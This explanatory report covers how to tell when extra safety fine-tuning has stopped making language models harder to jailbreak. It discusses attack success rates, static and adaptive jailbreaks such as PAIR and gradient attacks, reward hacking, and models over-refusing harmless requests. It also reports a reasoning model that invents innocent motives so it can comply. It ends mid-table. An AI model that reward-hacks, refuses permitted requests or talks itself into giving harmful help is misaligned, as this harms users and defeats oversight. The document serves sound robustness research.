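# Detecting When Additional Safety Fine-Tuning Has Stopped Improving Robustness

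## Safety fine-tuning, jailbreaks and what a flat score can mean

Safety fine-tuning is any training after a language model's initial general training that aims to make the model decline harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past its refusals. To test whether it worked, developers attack the model and count how many attacks succeed. At some point, another round of training may not change that count. This could mean that the training is no longer making the model harder to attack, or that it is doing so in ways the count doesn't measure. The count also sometimes falls even though new kinds of attack work as well as before.

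### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, producing a base model. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including toxic ones, because prediction was its only objective. It has not learned to treat questions as requests or to refuse them.

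The training that follows pretraining is called post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce similar answers. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons that record which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

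Many recipes end with a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing well. The labels overlap a little, since RLHF is both preference training and reinforcement learning. Tulu 3, an openly available family of models, includes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each step: the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used these four checkpoints to compare how much effort it takes to attack a model at each stage.

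Safety examples can enter at any of these later steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they are harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers, which is called refusal training. In preference training, they are comparisons in which the refusal is preferred to the harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, the reward favours declining. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model, collects the attacks that worked and trains the model on them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers also increasingly get their gains in general ability from post-training. Safety examples therefore adjust the same parameters as a great deal of material about code, mathematics and following instructions, so a robustness score for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

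### Jailbreaks, attackers and budgets

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this down as a short chain. The attacker starts from a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and applies some transformation T, which gives a new prompt T(P). The model answers with R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak has succeeded if

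Judge(R, P) = true,

that is, if the answer fulfils the *original* request. The judge looks at P and never at T(P), because the disguise may have changed the wording so much that nobody could match the answer against it.

The transformation is separate from the harm. Role-play framing can be used to request help with weapons or fraud, and the fraud request could also be written in code. Attacks that work in the same way form an attack family, whatever they ask for. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the tested domains.

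Robustness here means a model's resistance to a stated class of attackers with a stated budget. The class covers what the attackers can access and which methods they use. Black-box attackers can only send prompts and read replies, whereas white-box attackers have the model's parameters and can use them to compute which changes to a prompt would weaken its refusals. The budget may be a number of attempts, an amount of computation, a sum of money or hours of skilled work.

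The answer depends on both halves of the definition. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) illustrates the effect of the class of attacker by comparing Anthropic models. An automated search that kept rewriting its prompts broke Opus 4.8 on 8.52% of harmful requests and the newer Fable 5.1 on 8.75%, so someone who had run only the search would have called the two models about equally robust. But a single persuasive rewording, with no search, worked on 3.00% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 7.63% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the comparison is imperfect.

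Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that are asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test with a budget of ten attempts that records only whether the attacker got through would score both at 100% attack success, hiding the tenfold difference in effort. Computer security has long measured a system by its "work factor", the effort needed to break it, and several recent evaluations of language models do something similar. For example, Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak by random search through known techniques would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

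### What goes into an attack success rate

Most evaluations still report the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (harmful requests on which the attack obtains harmful help) ÷ (harmful requests attacked)

Suppose a developer disguises 200 harmful requests with the same attack and gets harmful help on 48 of them. The ASR is 48/200, or 24%. If the model would have helped with 10 of those 200 when asked plainly, the attack accounts for only 19 of the 24 percentage points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of difference alongside the ASR. Across the eight models tested, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

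For harmful questions, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) instead counts only those that the model refused before the attack. If the 10 easy requests in the example are among the 48 successes, the attack overturned 38 of 190 refusals, or 20%. The result for the same model under the same attack can therefore be reported as 24%, 19 points or 20%, depending on the measure used, which a chart of results may not specify.

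The unit of counting matters too. When Franco ran fixed disguises against Opus 4.8, 80 attempts out of 46,956 succeeded, or 0.17%. Those attempts were 7,826 requests disguised in six ways each. If every success fell on a different request, the share of requests that gave way to at least one disguise would be 1.0%, six times the published figure. (Where an attacker gets several tries at each request, the usual measure is ASR@k, the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

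Fixed disguises like these make up a static test, which is a set of attack prompts written before the model under test was trained. Static tests take few resources to run, and every checkpoint gets exactly the same prompts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a typical small one, with 98 harmful requests and one ready-made framing for each, so a single changed answer moves the ASR by about one percentage point. The weakness of static tests is that prompts leak into training. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train against published prompts and raise their scores without making the model more robust, so they keep their own attacks secret. The security company Gray Swan also keeps secret the test items behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how current models behave under attack.

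An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular model or defence it faces, while a static attack uses no feedback from the target. An attack in which a second model rewrites a harmful request once, without seeing the target's reply, is still static in the sense that Timm and colleagues use. It becomes adaptive if the second model reads the refusal and tries again. The difference in results can be large. Against Anthropic's Fable 5, Franco measured 0.04% for static disguises and 5.02% for the adaptive search.

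A judge, sometimes a person but now usually another model, also has to decide which answers count as harmful help. This is hard because an answer can open with a refusal and then help anyway, or sound eager and contain nothing useful. Franco counted a success only when four of five judge models agreed. Judging errors alone are enough to change a score. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark, for example, flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violations.

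Finally, a model can lower its ASR by refusing more of everything. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. ASR doesn't measure this, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with a separate test of whether the refusals hold under common attacks. The MLCommons results show why it matters to test harmless requests too. Surprisingly, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models had learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless content, whether they had failed to understand the disguised prompts, or whether the judge had misread their answers.

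### Four readings of a score

Put the score on one side and robustness on the other, and there are four possibilities after an extra round of safety fine-tuning.

| | Robustness improves | Robustness does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Score improves** | Real progress, and the test registers it | Familiarity with the test: the model resists the attacks in it and few others |
| **Score stays flat** | Hidden progress: the model is harder to attack, but the test cannot register the change | True plateau: more training of the same kind no longer makes the model harder to attack |

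The table assumes that the test has stayed the same. An earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points between plain and attacked requests, and the new version reported 7.57. But the new version tested different models with different requests and attacks, and it used a different judge, so Maple and colleagues say that the lower number is not direct evidence of safer models.

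The score is misleading in two of the four cells. A flat score can hide progress when the scoring is too coarse, or when the model already has the best possible score (a measurement ceiling, which appears as a floor when ASR is plotted). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an example. The institute's specialists attacked two leading systems released six months apart, and in both they found a universal jailbreak that extracted help with biological misuse. A score of "broken or not broken" would show no change between the two systems. But the first jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes using a technique that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and a new technique, roughly forty times the effort. The developers had added monitoring as well as safety training, so the example does not show how much of the improvement came from the training.

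A score that improves without a matching gain in robustness is the more dangerous error, because nobody looks for a problem. *SecOPD* (2026) reports a case from the related field of prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model is processing. A training-based defence called Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of static attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, and that of a simple adaptive attack from 99.0% to 5.5%. But an attacker optimised against the defended model succeeded on 94.0% of examples, compared with 97.9% when there was no defence. A different training method in the same study held an attacker of the same type to 9.0%, so such attackers don't defeat every defence. Meta-SecAlign had apparently learned to resist familiar kinds of attack, which is enough to improve the score, and nothing here suggests that it had been trained on the test prompts.

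A developer's next month of work should depend on which cell they are in. In a true plateau, another batch of similar examples won't improve robustness and may well teach the model to refuse more harmless requests. It is better to work on different data, such as attack families that the training has left out, or on safeguards outside the model. If the flat score hides progress, the developer should continue the training and replace the test. If the model has merely overfit to the test, the developer needs new attacks first, because without them no result can show whether different data has helped.

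Safeguards outside the model are usually filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of them, so that one can catch what another misses. Xu and colleagues note that fine-tuning is expensive once per model but then adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, while many of the alternatives need extra computation on every query. When a company releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, users can switch off any filter around it, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that basic techniques also remove the trained refusals cheaply.

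## Refusal training: what more examples add

A few hundred examples of refusal training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the next few thousand usually change it much less. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, which holds for any model, and partly a result of what the extra examples contain.

### Why easy examples teach little

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit and written z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

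p(token) = exp(z of that token) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability of the token that comes next in the training answer (the target). This penalty is the cross-entropy loss. In terms of logits it equals −z(target) + log(sum of exp(z)), so its slope with respect to the target's logit is

−1 + exp(z(target)) ÷ sum of exp(z) = p − 1

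The example pushes the target token's logit up with a strength equal to the size of the slope, which is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. It also pushes every other token's logit down by that token's probability, and these downward pushes also total 1 − p.

Training pushes up the first token of a refusal with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. If a batch of 100 harmful requests contains 95 with p = 0.99 and five with p = 0.5, the 95 easy requests contribute a total of 0.95, while the five harder ones contribute 2.5, or nearly three-quarters of the batch's total.

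This calculation covers one token, but a refusal has many. The opening tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, a weakness called shallow alignment. The wording of an explanation can stay hard to predict long after the model has learned to refuse, so the loss may keep falling while the model learns phrasing. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the slopes, so a small slope doesn't always mean a small step. But if every example in the batch is easy, much of what the optimiser magnifies is likely to be phrasing.

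The calculation also covers only requests in the training data. A model can refuse a plain request with probability 0.99 and still refuse a disguised version of it only about half the time.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of a typical dataset is easy for two of Meta's chat models. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 training examples that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts, and only about 16% of the prompts drew a harmful answer at least a fifth of the time. If a developer added prompts from this collection at random, most of them would therefore be requests that the model already handles fairly well.

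### How many examples are enough

Meta ran an early experiment on dataset size for *Llama 2* (2023). Its developers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. They scored the answers with a reward model instead of counting successful attacks. As they added safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Attackers care mostly about the worst answers, so more data may still help after the average levels off.

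A year later, *WildTeaming at Scale* mixed growing amounts of WildJailbreak into 150,000 general training examples. The score averaged how often the model resisted harmful requests and how often it answered harmless ones. The first 2,000 safety examples improved the score significantly. Later ones added much less per example, but the score passed 95% only with far more data, up to 60,000 examples.

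More recent studies report good results from much less data. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to summarise the answer they would give and check the summary against a safety policy before replying. It compares training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples with training it on the full set of about 80,000. The model performed about as well with 500 examples as with all 80,000.

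However, Cao and colleagues went through each of the smaller sets 15 times and the full set only twice. Counting repeats, the model saw 7,500 examples when trained on the 500-example set and about 160,000 when trained on the full set, which is still a twentyfold reduction. A more serious limit is that they compared the sets only on plain requests and three static attacks. The model trained on the full set gave safe answers to between 84% and 98% of the prompts in those three attacks, but to only 72% under PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. They did not compare dataset sizes under adaptive attacks, where 80,000 examples had the most room to do better than 500.

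*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) used the smallest number of safety examples. It studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training on 1,000 reasoning problems, mainly from science and mathematics, turned a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model called s1.1-7B, but badly weakened its refusals. The new model helped with 80.2% of a set of plainly harmful requests, whereas the base models in the study helped with fewer than 5%. In its written reasoning, it often invented an innocent motive for the user and then complied. When Yong and Bach repeated the training with 50 safety examples mixed in, that share fell to 4.9%.

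The 50 examples restored a behaviour that earlier training had put there, so this result is not evidence that 50 examples can teach a model to refuse. The original model already refused, and the damaged reasoning models could still label 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. The examples were less effective against disguised requests. Three common attacks succeeded 14% to 17% of the time, and prompts from WildJailbreak 19.7%.

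Yong and Bach then tested whether more examples of the same kind would close that gap. A Llama-based model trained on 50 safety examples had an ASR of 24.6% on WildJailbreak, and one trained on all 1,000 examples from the same source did only slightly better, at 21.4%. A different training method, RECAP, reached 11.3% on the same test, which suggests that the apparent plateau was not the model's limit, although the comparison isn't clean because the training recipes differed. All 1,000 examples were undisguised harmful requests, and Yong and Bach conclude that the training data needs adversarial prompts.

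Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, ran a similar experiment with DPO, whose updates also shrink as training widens the gap between the better and the worse answer. They collected 2,949 harmful requests, disguised them in many ways and trained each model only on the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from it. This removed most of the easy examples and left between 2,153 and 6,410 per model. They tested the models on topics and attack styles that were not used in training, so a model could not do well just by recognising the disguise.

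Across four Llama and Qwen models, training on the full set cut the ASR by 10% to 30%. Three of the models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 examples. The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Stopping at 2,000 examples would have been about right for the other three but too early for this one, and the developer could not have predicted that from its size or the public descriptions of its training.

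### What the extra examples contain

Safety examples differ in kind as well as number. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared different kinds by starting each training run from the base model Llama 2 7B, keeping the general training data the same and changing only the safety data. In the table, "disguised" covers both jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts written to look like them.

| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests | Refusal of harmless disguised requests |
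|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Refusal training on disguised examples can still improve robustness after plain examples have stopped helping. Suppose a developer has only plain examples and tests only with plain requests. The ASR is down to 1.9%, the model refuses nearly everything in the training set, and another 10,000 plain examples would hardly lower the ASR. Yet disguised requests still succeed 57.5% of the time, and refusal training on disguised examples, with the same loss function and base model, lowers that rate to 2.5%.

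The disguised test prompts came from the same generator as the disguised training prompts, which makes the result look better than it should. The improvement carried over, at least in part, to jailbreak templates that people had written independently, where the ASR was 43.7% with plain safety data and 14.0% with all four kinds.

It is less clear how many attack families the data needs to include. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles in training from one to 12 and found that the amount of data mattered more than its variety. But when Cao and colleagues added examples from three more attack methods to their WildJailbreak data, the model became more resistant to two attacks it had not trained on. Variety may not explain all of that improvement, because the larger set had about 80,000 examples rather than 63,000. The two studies also used different tests. Garcia-Gasulla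 and colleagues used fixed disguises, while both unfamiliar attacks in the other study adapted to the model, and one of them, TAP, works much like the PAIR attack in the added data. Variety may matter mainly when the training data includes an attack similar to the one the model later faces.

A curve can also flatten because the additional examples are worse than the first ones. *MART* (2023) varied the amount of safety data by loosening or tightening a quality threshold, so quality fell whenever quantity rose. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of examples. In *DataRx* (2026), chat models received safety data while learning to solve school mathematics problems. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset cut the ASR significantly, but with examples from the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as the proportion of supposedly safe data increased. A developer who had tried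 only BeaverTails might well have concluded that refusal training didn't work on these models.

### Training on the model's own failures

If easy examples teach little, the obvious remedy is to find hard ones. Gupta and colleagues let the model's own mistakes pick them out. For each prompt they computed a harmful rate, the share of the 64 sampled answers that at least two of three judge models called harmful. They dropped prompts with a rate of 0, which left nothing to correct. They also dropped the handful with a rate of 1, because the training answer was always one of the model's own safe replies and these prompts had none. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. (This is close to a single round of adversarial training.)

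They then trained each model on the hardest half of its prompts and, separately, on a random half. Everything else stayed the same, including the safe answer for each prompt. In two further versions, they alternated the same harmful prompts one for one with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, which put an innocent request inside a framing such as role-play or a hypothetical.

| Training | 8B: ASR | 8B: refusal, jailbreak-like harmless | 8B: refusal, plain harmless | 3B: ASR | 3B: refusal, jailbreak-like harmless | 3B: refusal, plain harmless |
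|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

The ASR columns use WildJailbreak's test prompts. Training on about 1,200 harmful prompts lowered the ASR from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but the models also refused many more harmless prompts. On two test sets of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. On ordinary harmless prompts, they rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%.

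To check that fine-tuning in general was not to blame, Gupta and colleagues trained control models on the same number of plain harmless prompts. Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts went up by only 3 to 10 points, so the harmful prompts were responsible for most of the rise. The control has an awkward result too. The 3B model's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on harmless prompts alone. Some of the apparent benefit of safety data for that model may therefore have little to do with safety data. (The 8B control didn't improve, and both controls did worse on a set of clearly harmful requests.)

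Mixing in jailbreak-like harmless prompts recovered a good part of the lost helpfulness. It reduced refusals of such prompts to 30–51% for the 8B model and 52–72% for the 3B model, but raised ASR by 2 to 6 points. Neither model fully recovered its original helpfulness. On a second set of jailbreaks, from WildGuardMix, the 8B model trained on the random half with mixing had an ASR of 4.4%, compared with 3.2% before any of this training. It also refused 39.8% of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts, up from 20.2%. The difference in ASR is small and may be noise, but this test shows no sign that the training helped.

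The comparison between the hardest half and a random half is a small example of a measurement ceiling. Without mixing, the choice seemed to make almost no difference, because both versions had pushed the ASR close to zero. With mixing, the ASR stayed high enough to show a difference. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half left it 2.8 points lower than training on a random half did, and on the 3B model 3.4 points lower, a reduction of 35% to 50%. However, the 8B model also refused more of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-like harmless prompts after training on the hardest half (49.0%) than after training on a random half (30.0%). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the broader selection taught the model finer distinctions, while the hardest prompts pushed it towards refusing jailbreak-like prompts in general.

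They reported results only at the halfway point because, they argued, the remaining prompts were too easy to teach much. In the easier half for the 8B model, 76% of prompts had drawn a harmful answer at most three times in 64, and 39% only once. This fits the gradient calculation well, but their argument rests on the difficulty of the prompts, and they chose the cutoff after looking at those difficulties. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, so other families may respond differently.

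### When a lower ASR is not an improvement

The mixed versions refuse fewer harmless requests than the unmixed ones but let more attacks through, so Gupta and colleagues' description of them as strictly better trade-offs isn't quite supported. The choice between them depends on how much each kind of error matters.

Suppose the 8B model receives 1,000 jailbreak-like prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. With mixing in both cases, training on the hardest half instead of a random half would prevent about three harmful answers but make the model refuse about 170 more harmless requests. Many developers would accept that tradeoff if the harmful answers helped someone build a biological weapon, but probably not if they were rude jokes.

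The extra refusals may also represent less robustness than they seem to. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to safety training that teaches the model to associate refusal with surface features of the harmful examples, which harmless requests can share. If the extra refusals arise this way, an attack without those features may still succeed, and a test made of familiar jailbreaks won't reveal it. Gupta and colleagues used only fixed sets of prompts, so their results can't show whether a model recognises harm or only the surface features that usually accompany it.

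The same mechanism suggests which harmless examples to add. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, harmless training data that closely resembled the harmful data kept over-refusal down while the ASR on one benchmark still fell from 84.55% to 9.70%. Less similar harmless data gave a lower ASR but more refusals. The type of safe answer also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, explanations of why a request is a problem, and both, using 256 to 2,048 safety examples. Models trained on explanations alone wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests at every dataset size, so adding data did not make up for a poor choice of answer type.

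An ordinary helpfulness test can miss the false refusals that come with more safety data. When trained on all of its safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of normal prompts, and its average helpfulness score was unchanged. But Meta's developers also tested it on 210 borderline prompts they had written, which were harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. On these, the false refusal rate was much higher and rose with the amount of safety data.

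How soon the damage appears depends on the model. In the DPO study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct refused more than 20% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after about 4,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct held steady at first, but when Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues extended the training to 50,000 examples, it refused 35% on the same test and 70% on a harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct barely changed even at 100,000. Size plays some part. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that smaller models needed a larger share of safety data and had more trouble balancing unsafe answers against false refusals.

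A model can also reach a low ASR without refusing many harmless requests. With all four kinds of data, *WildTeaming at Scale* reduced the ASR on disguised requests to 1.7% while the model refused only 1.6% of the harmless ones. The best mixed version in Gupta and colleagues' self-mined study, using harmless prompts from the same collection, still refused 30%. *WildTeaming at Scale* started with a base model and used about 50,000 jailbreak-like harmless examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues added about 1,200 to a model that had already been through safety training. The two studies also used different judges, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, the 30% is more likely due to a shortage of suitable harmless examples than to a limit of refusal training.

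## Preference training and reinforcement learning: when later stages lower robustness

Most models go through preference training and reinforcement learning after refusal training. These stages can make a model harder to attack, but they can also undo part of what refusal training achieved. In reinforcement learning, the training signal can also vanish while the model still gives unsafe answers.

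### When every answer earns the same reward

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and a reward model or a program scores each of them. The training then compares every answer with its own group. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

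Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer earns 0. If seven of eight answers are safe, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each safe answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the unsafe one about −2.65, so the update pushes hard against the single failure. If all eight are safe, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the group teaches nothing. (Real implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

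Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If each of G answers is safe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each answer has a probability p = 0.9 of being safe, 57% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe answers. At p = 0.99, only about 8% of groups contain an unsafe answer that the model can learn from. The model still has something to learn, since an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would get an unsafe answer about 63% of the time. Groups of 64 would include an unsafe answer 47% of the time, but the model would have to write eight times as many answers.

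The formula is symmetrical, so the signal also vanishes on prompts where the model nearly always fails. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. Many recipes also reward variety in the answers, and that reward still affects training after the advantages reach zero. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers became more varied but stayed common. Tiny updates late in a training run can mean that the model has mastered its prompts or is failing them completely, and a developer has to check the rewards to tell which.

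Uniform groups become more common as training goes on, at least on the reasoning tasks in *AAPO* (2025). One remedy is to discard them. Alibaba's developers built the training set described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by sampling eight answers to each harmful prompt and dropping every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This saves computation but removes the prompts that the model always answers unsafely.

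Another remedy is to create a contrast artificially by adding invented failures to a group of correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that this gives the correct answers a positive advantage, which grows with each invented failure, but that the larger advantage does not improve performance. Chen and colleagues also tried three methods that other researchers had designed for zero-advantage groups, and none beat ordinary GRPO on average safety.

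Training on examples of safe answers seems to help more than ordinary GRPO alone. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO reduced harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts from 38.35% to 30.10%. Chen and colleagues' method, which also trains the model directly on written safe answers, reached 2.00%. That method changed several other things too, but a purely supervised method reached 7.35% with the same training data. The 30% was therefore a limit of that GRPO recipe, and the model could do much better.

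A weak training signal can still be useful. In *CHASE* (2026), a model refused most plain harmful requests and complied with most disguised ones, so both kinds of prompt gave almost no gradient. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on disguised requests from 0% to 48%. The refusals were inconsistent, and the next step was to collect the good ones for supervised fine-tuning.

### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

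Even a strong reward signal may train the wrong behaviour. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that trains against it for long enough may find answers that score well for bad reasons, which is called reward over-optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the typical pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls.

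Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known study of reward model over-optimisation in 2022. They used a "gold-standard" reward model to measure true quality and optimised against imperfect copies of it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the copies' scores and the gold-standard scores grows with the strength of optimisation, along curves that simple formulas can predict. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model between rounds reduced over-optimisation with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

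These studies concern general preferences. With a safety reward, the easiest way to score well is to refuse everything. Alibaba's developers showed this by training Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for any answer their safety classifier accepted and 0 for any other. In non-thinking mode, where the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100% and the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%.

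They then tried a mixed reward that penalised unsafe answers most and refusals somewhat less, and otherwise rewarded helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard, a classifier not used in training, rated 98.1% of answers safe. A second independent judge rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%, but still found 13.5% unsafe. If the model had mainly learned to fool the classifier that rewarded it, its scores from both outside judges should not have improved this much.

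Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested over-optimisation more directly in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Without training a model, they sampled up to 256 answers to each harmful prompt, removed those that a safety classifier rejected and kept the remaining answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers means optimising more strongly. They then used another classifier to check how often the chosen answer was unsafe despite passing the first.

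With one reward model, that share rose from 9.1% with a single sample to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model ranking the same answers, it fell to 6.8%. The results differed because the first reward model more often ranked an unsafe answer highest when both safe and unsafe answers had passed the filter.

A filter's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Wachi and colleagues show that if 1% of all samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the chance of choosing one is about 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring answers, so something similar could happen in training, but training changes the model along the way, so these percentages may not apply. Results with the second reward model show that stronger optimisation doesn't have to make answers less safe.

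### Measuring attacks in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model that processes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion, or 4 TFLOPs.

They tested three kinds of attack:

- **Template attack:** each attempt puts the request into a ready-made disguise chosen at random. The cost is one answer from the target model and one verdict from the judge.
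- **Iterative refinement:** this is PAIR, the adaptive attack from the previous section, which adds the cost of running the model that rewrites the prompts.
- **Gradient-based attack:** a white-box attacker searches for a string of tokens that weakens the model's refusals. Each step tests 128 candidate strings, so it costs far more than a step of the other two.

The attacker stops at the first success or after ten queries. For each query budget, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the average computation spent per request and the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded so far. They plot that share against computation to get a risk-compute curve.

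Suppose an attack uses 5 TFLOPs per query and is tried on 100 requests. The first query breaks 30 requests, so the attacker retries only the other 70. The average computation per request after two queries is 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 TFLOPs. If the attacker has now broken 50 requests, the computation needed to reach 50% risk is 8.5 TFLOPs. If the attack never breaks half of the requests within ten queries, this measure is infinite. Another measure, average efficiency, summarises how much risk rises per unit of computation across the whole curve.

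The absolute totals need some caution because one verdict from the judge should take roughly 32 TFLOPs at the text lengths Ehghaghi and colleagues report, yet they put the total compute for reaching 50% risk on one model at 9.2 TFLOPs. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable than the totals.

### Four checkpoints of one model

The Tulu 3 checkpoints show how each training stage changed one 8-billion-parameter model. The last checkpoint, RLVR, comes after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. The results below are averages over ten runs on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set.

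| Checkpoint | ASR, template | ASR, refinement | ASR, gradient | TFLOPs to 50% risk, template | TFLOPs to 50% risk, refinement | TFLOPs to 50% risk, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | 50% | 42% | 31% | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| DPO | 67% | 75% | 52% | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
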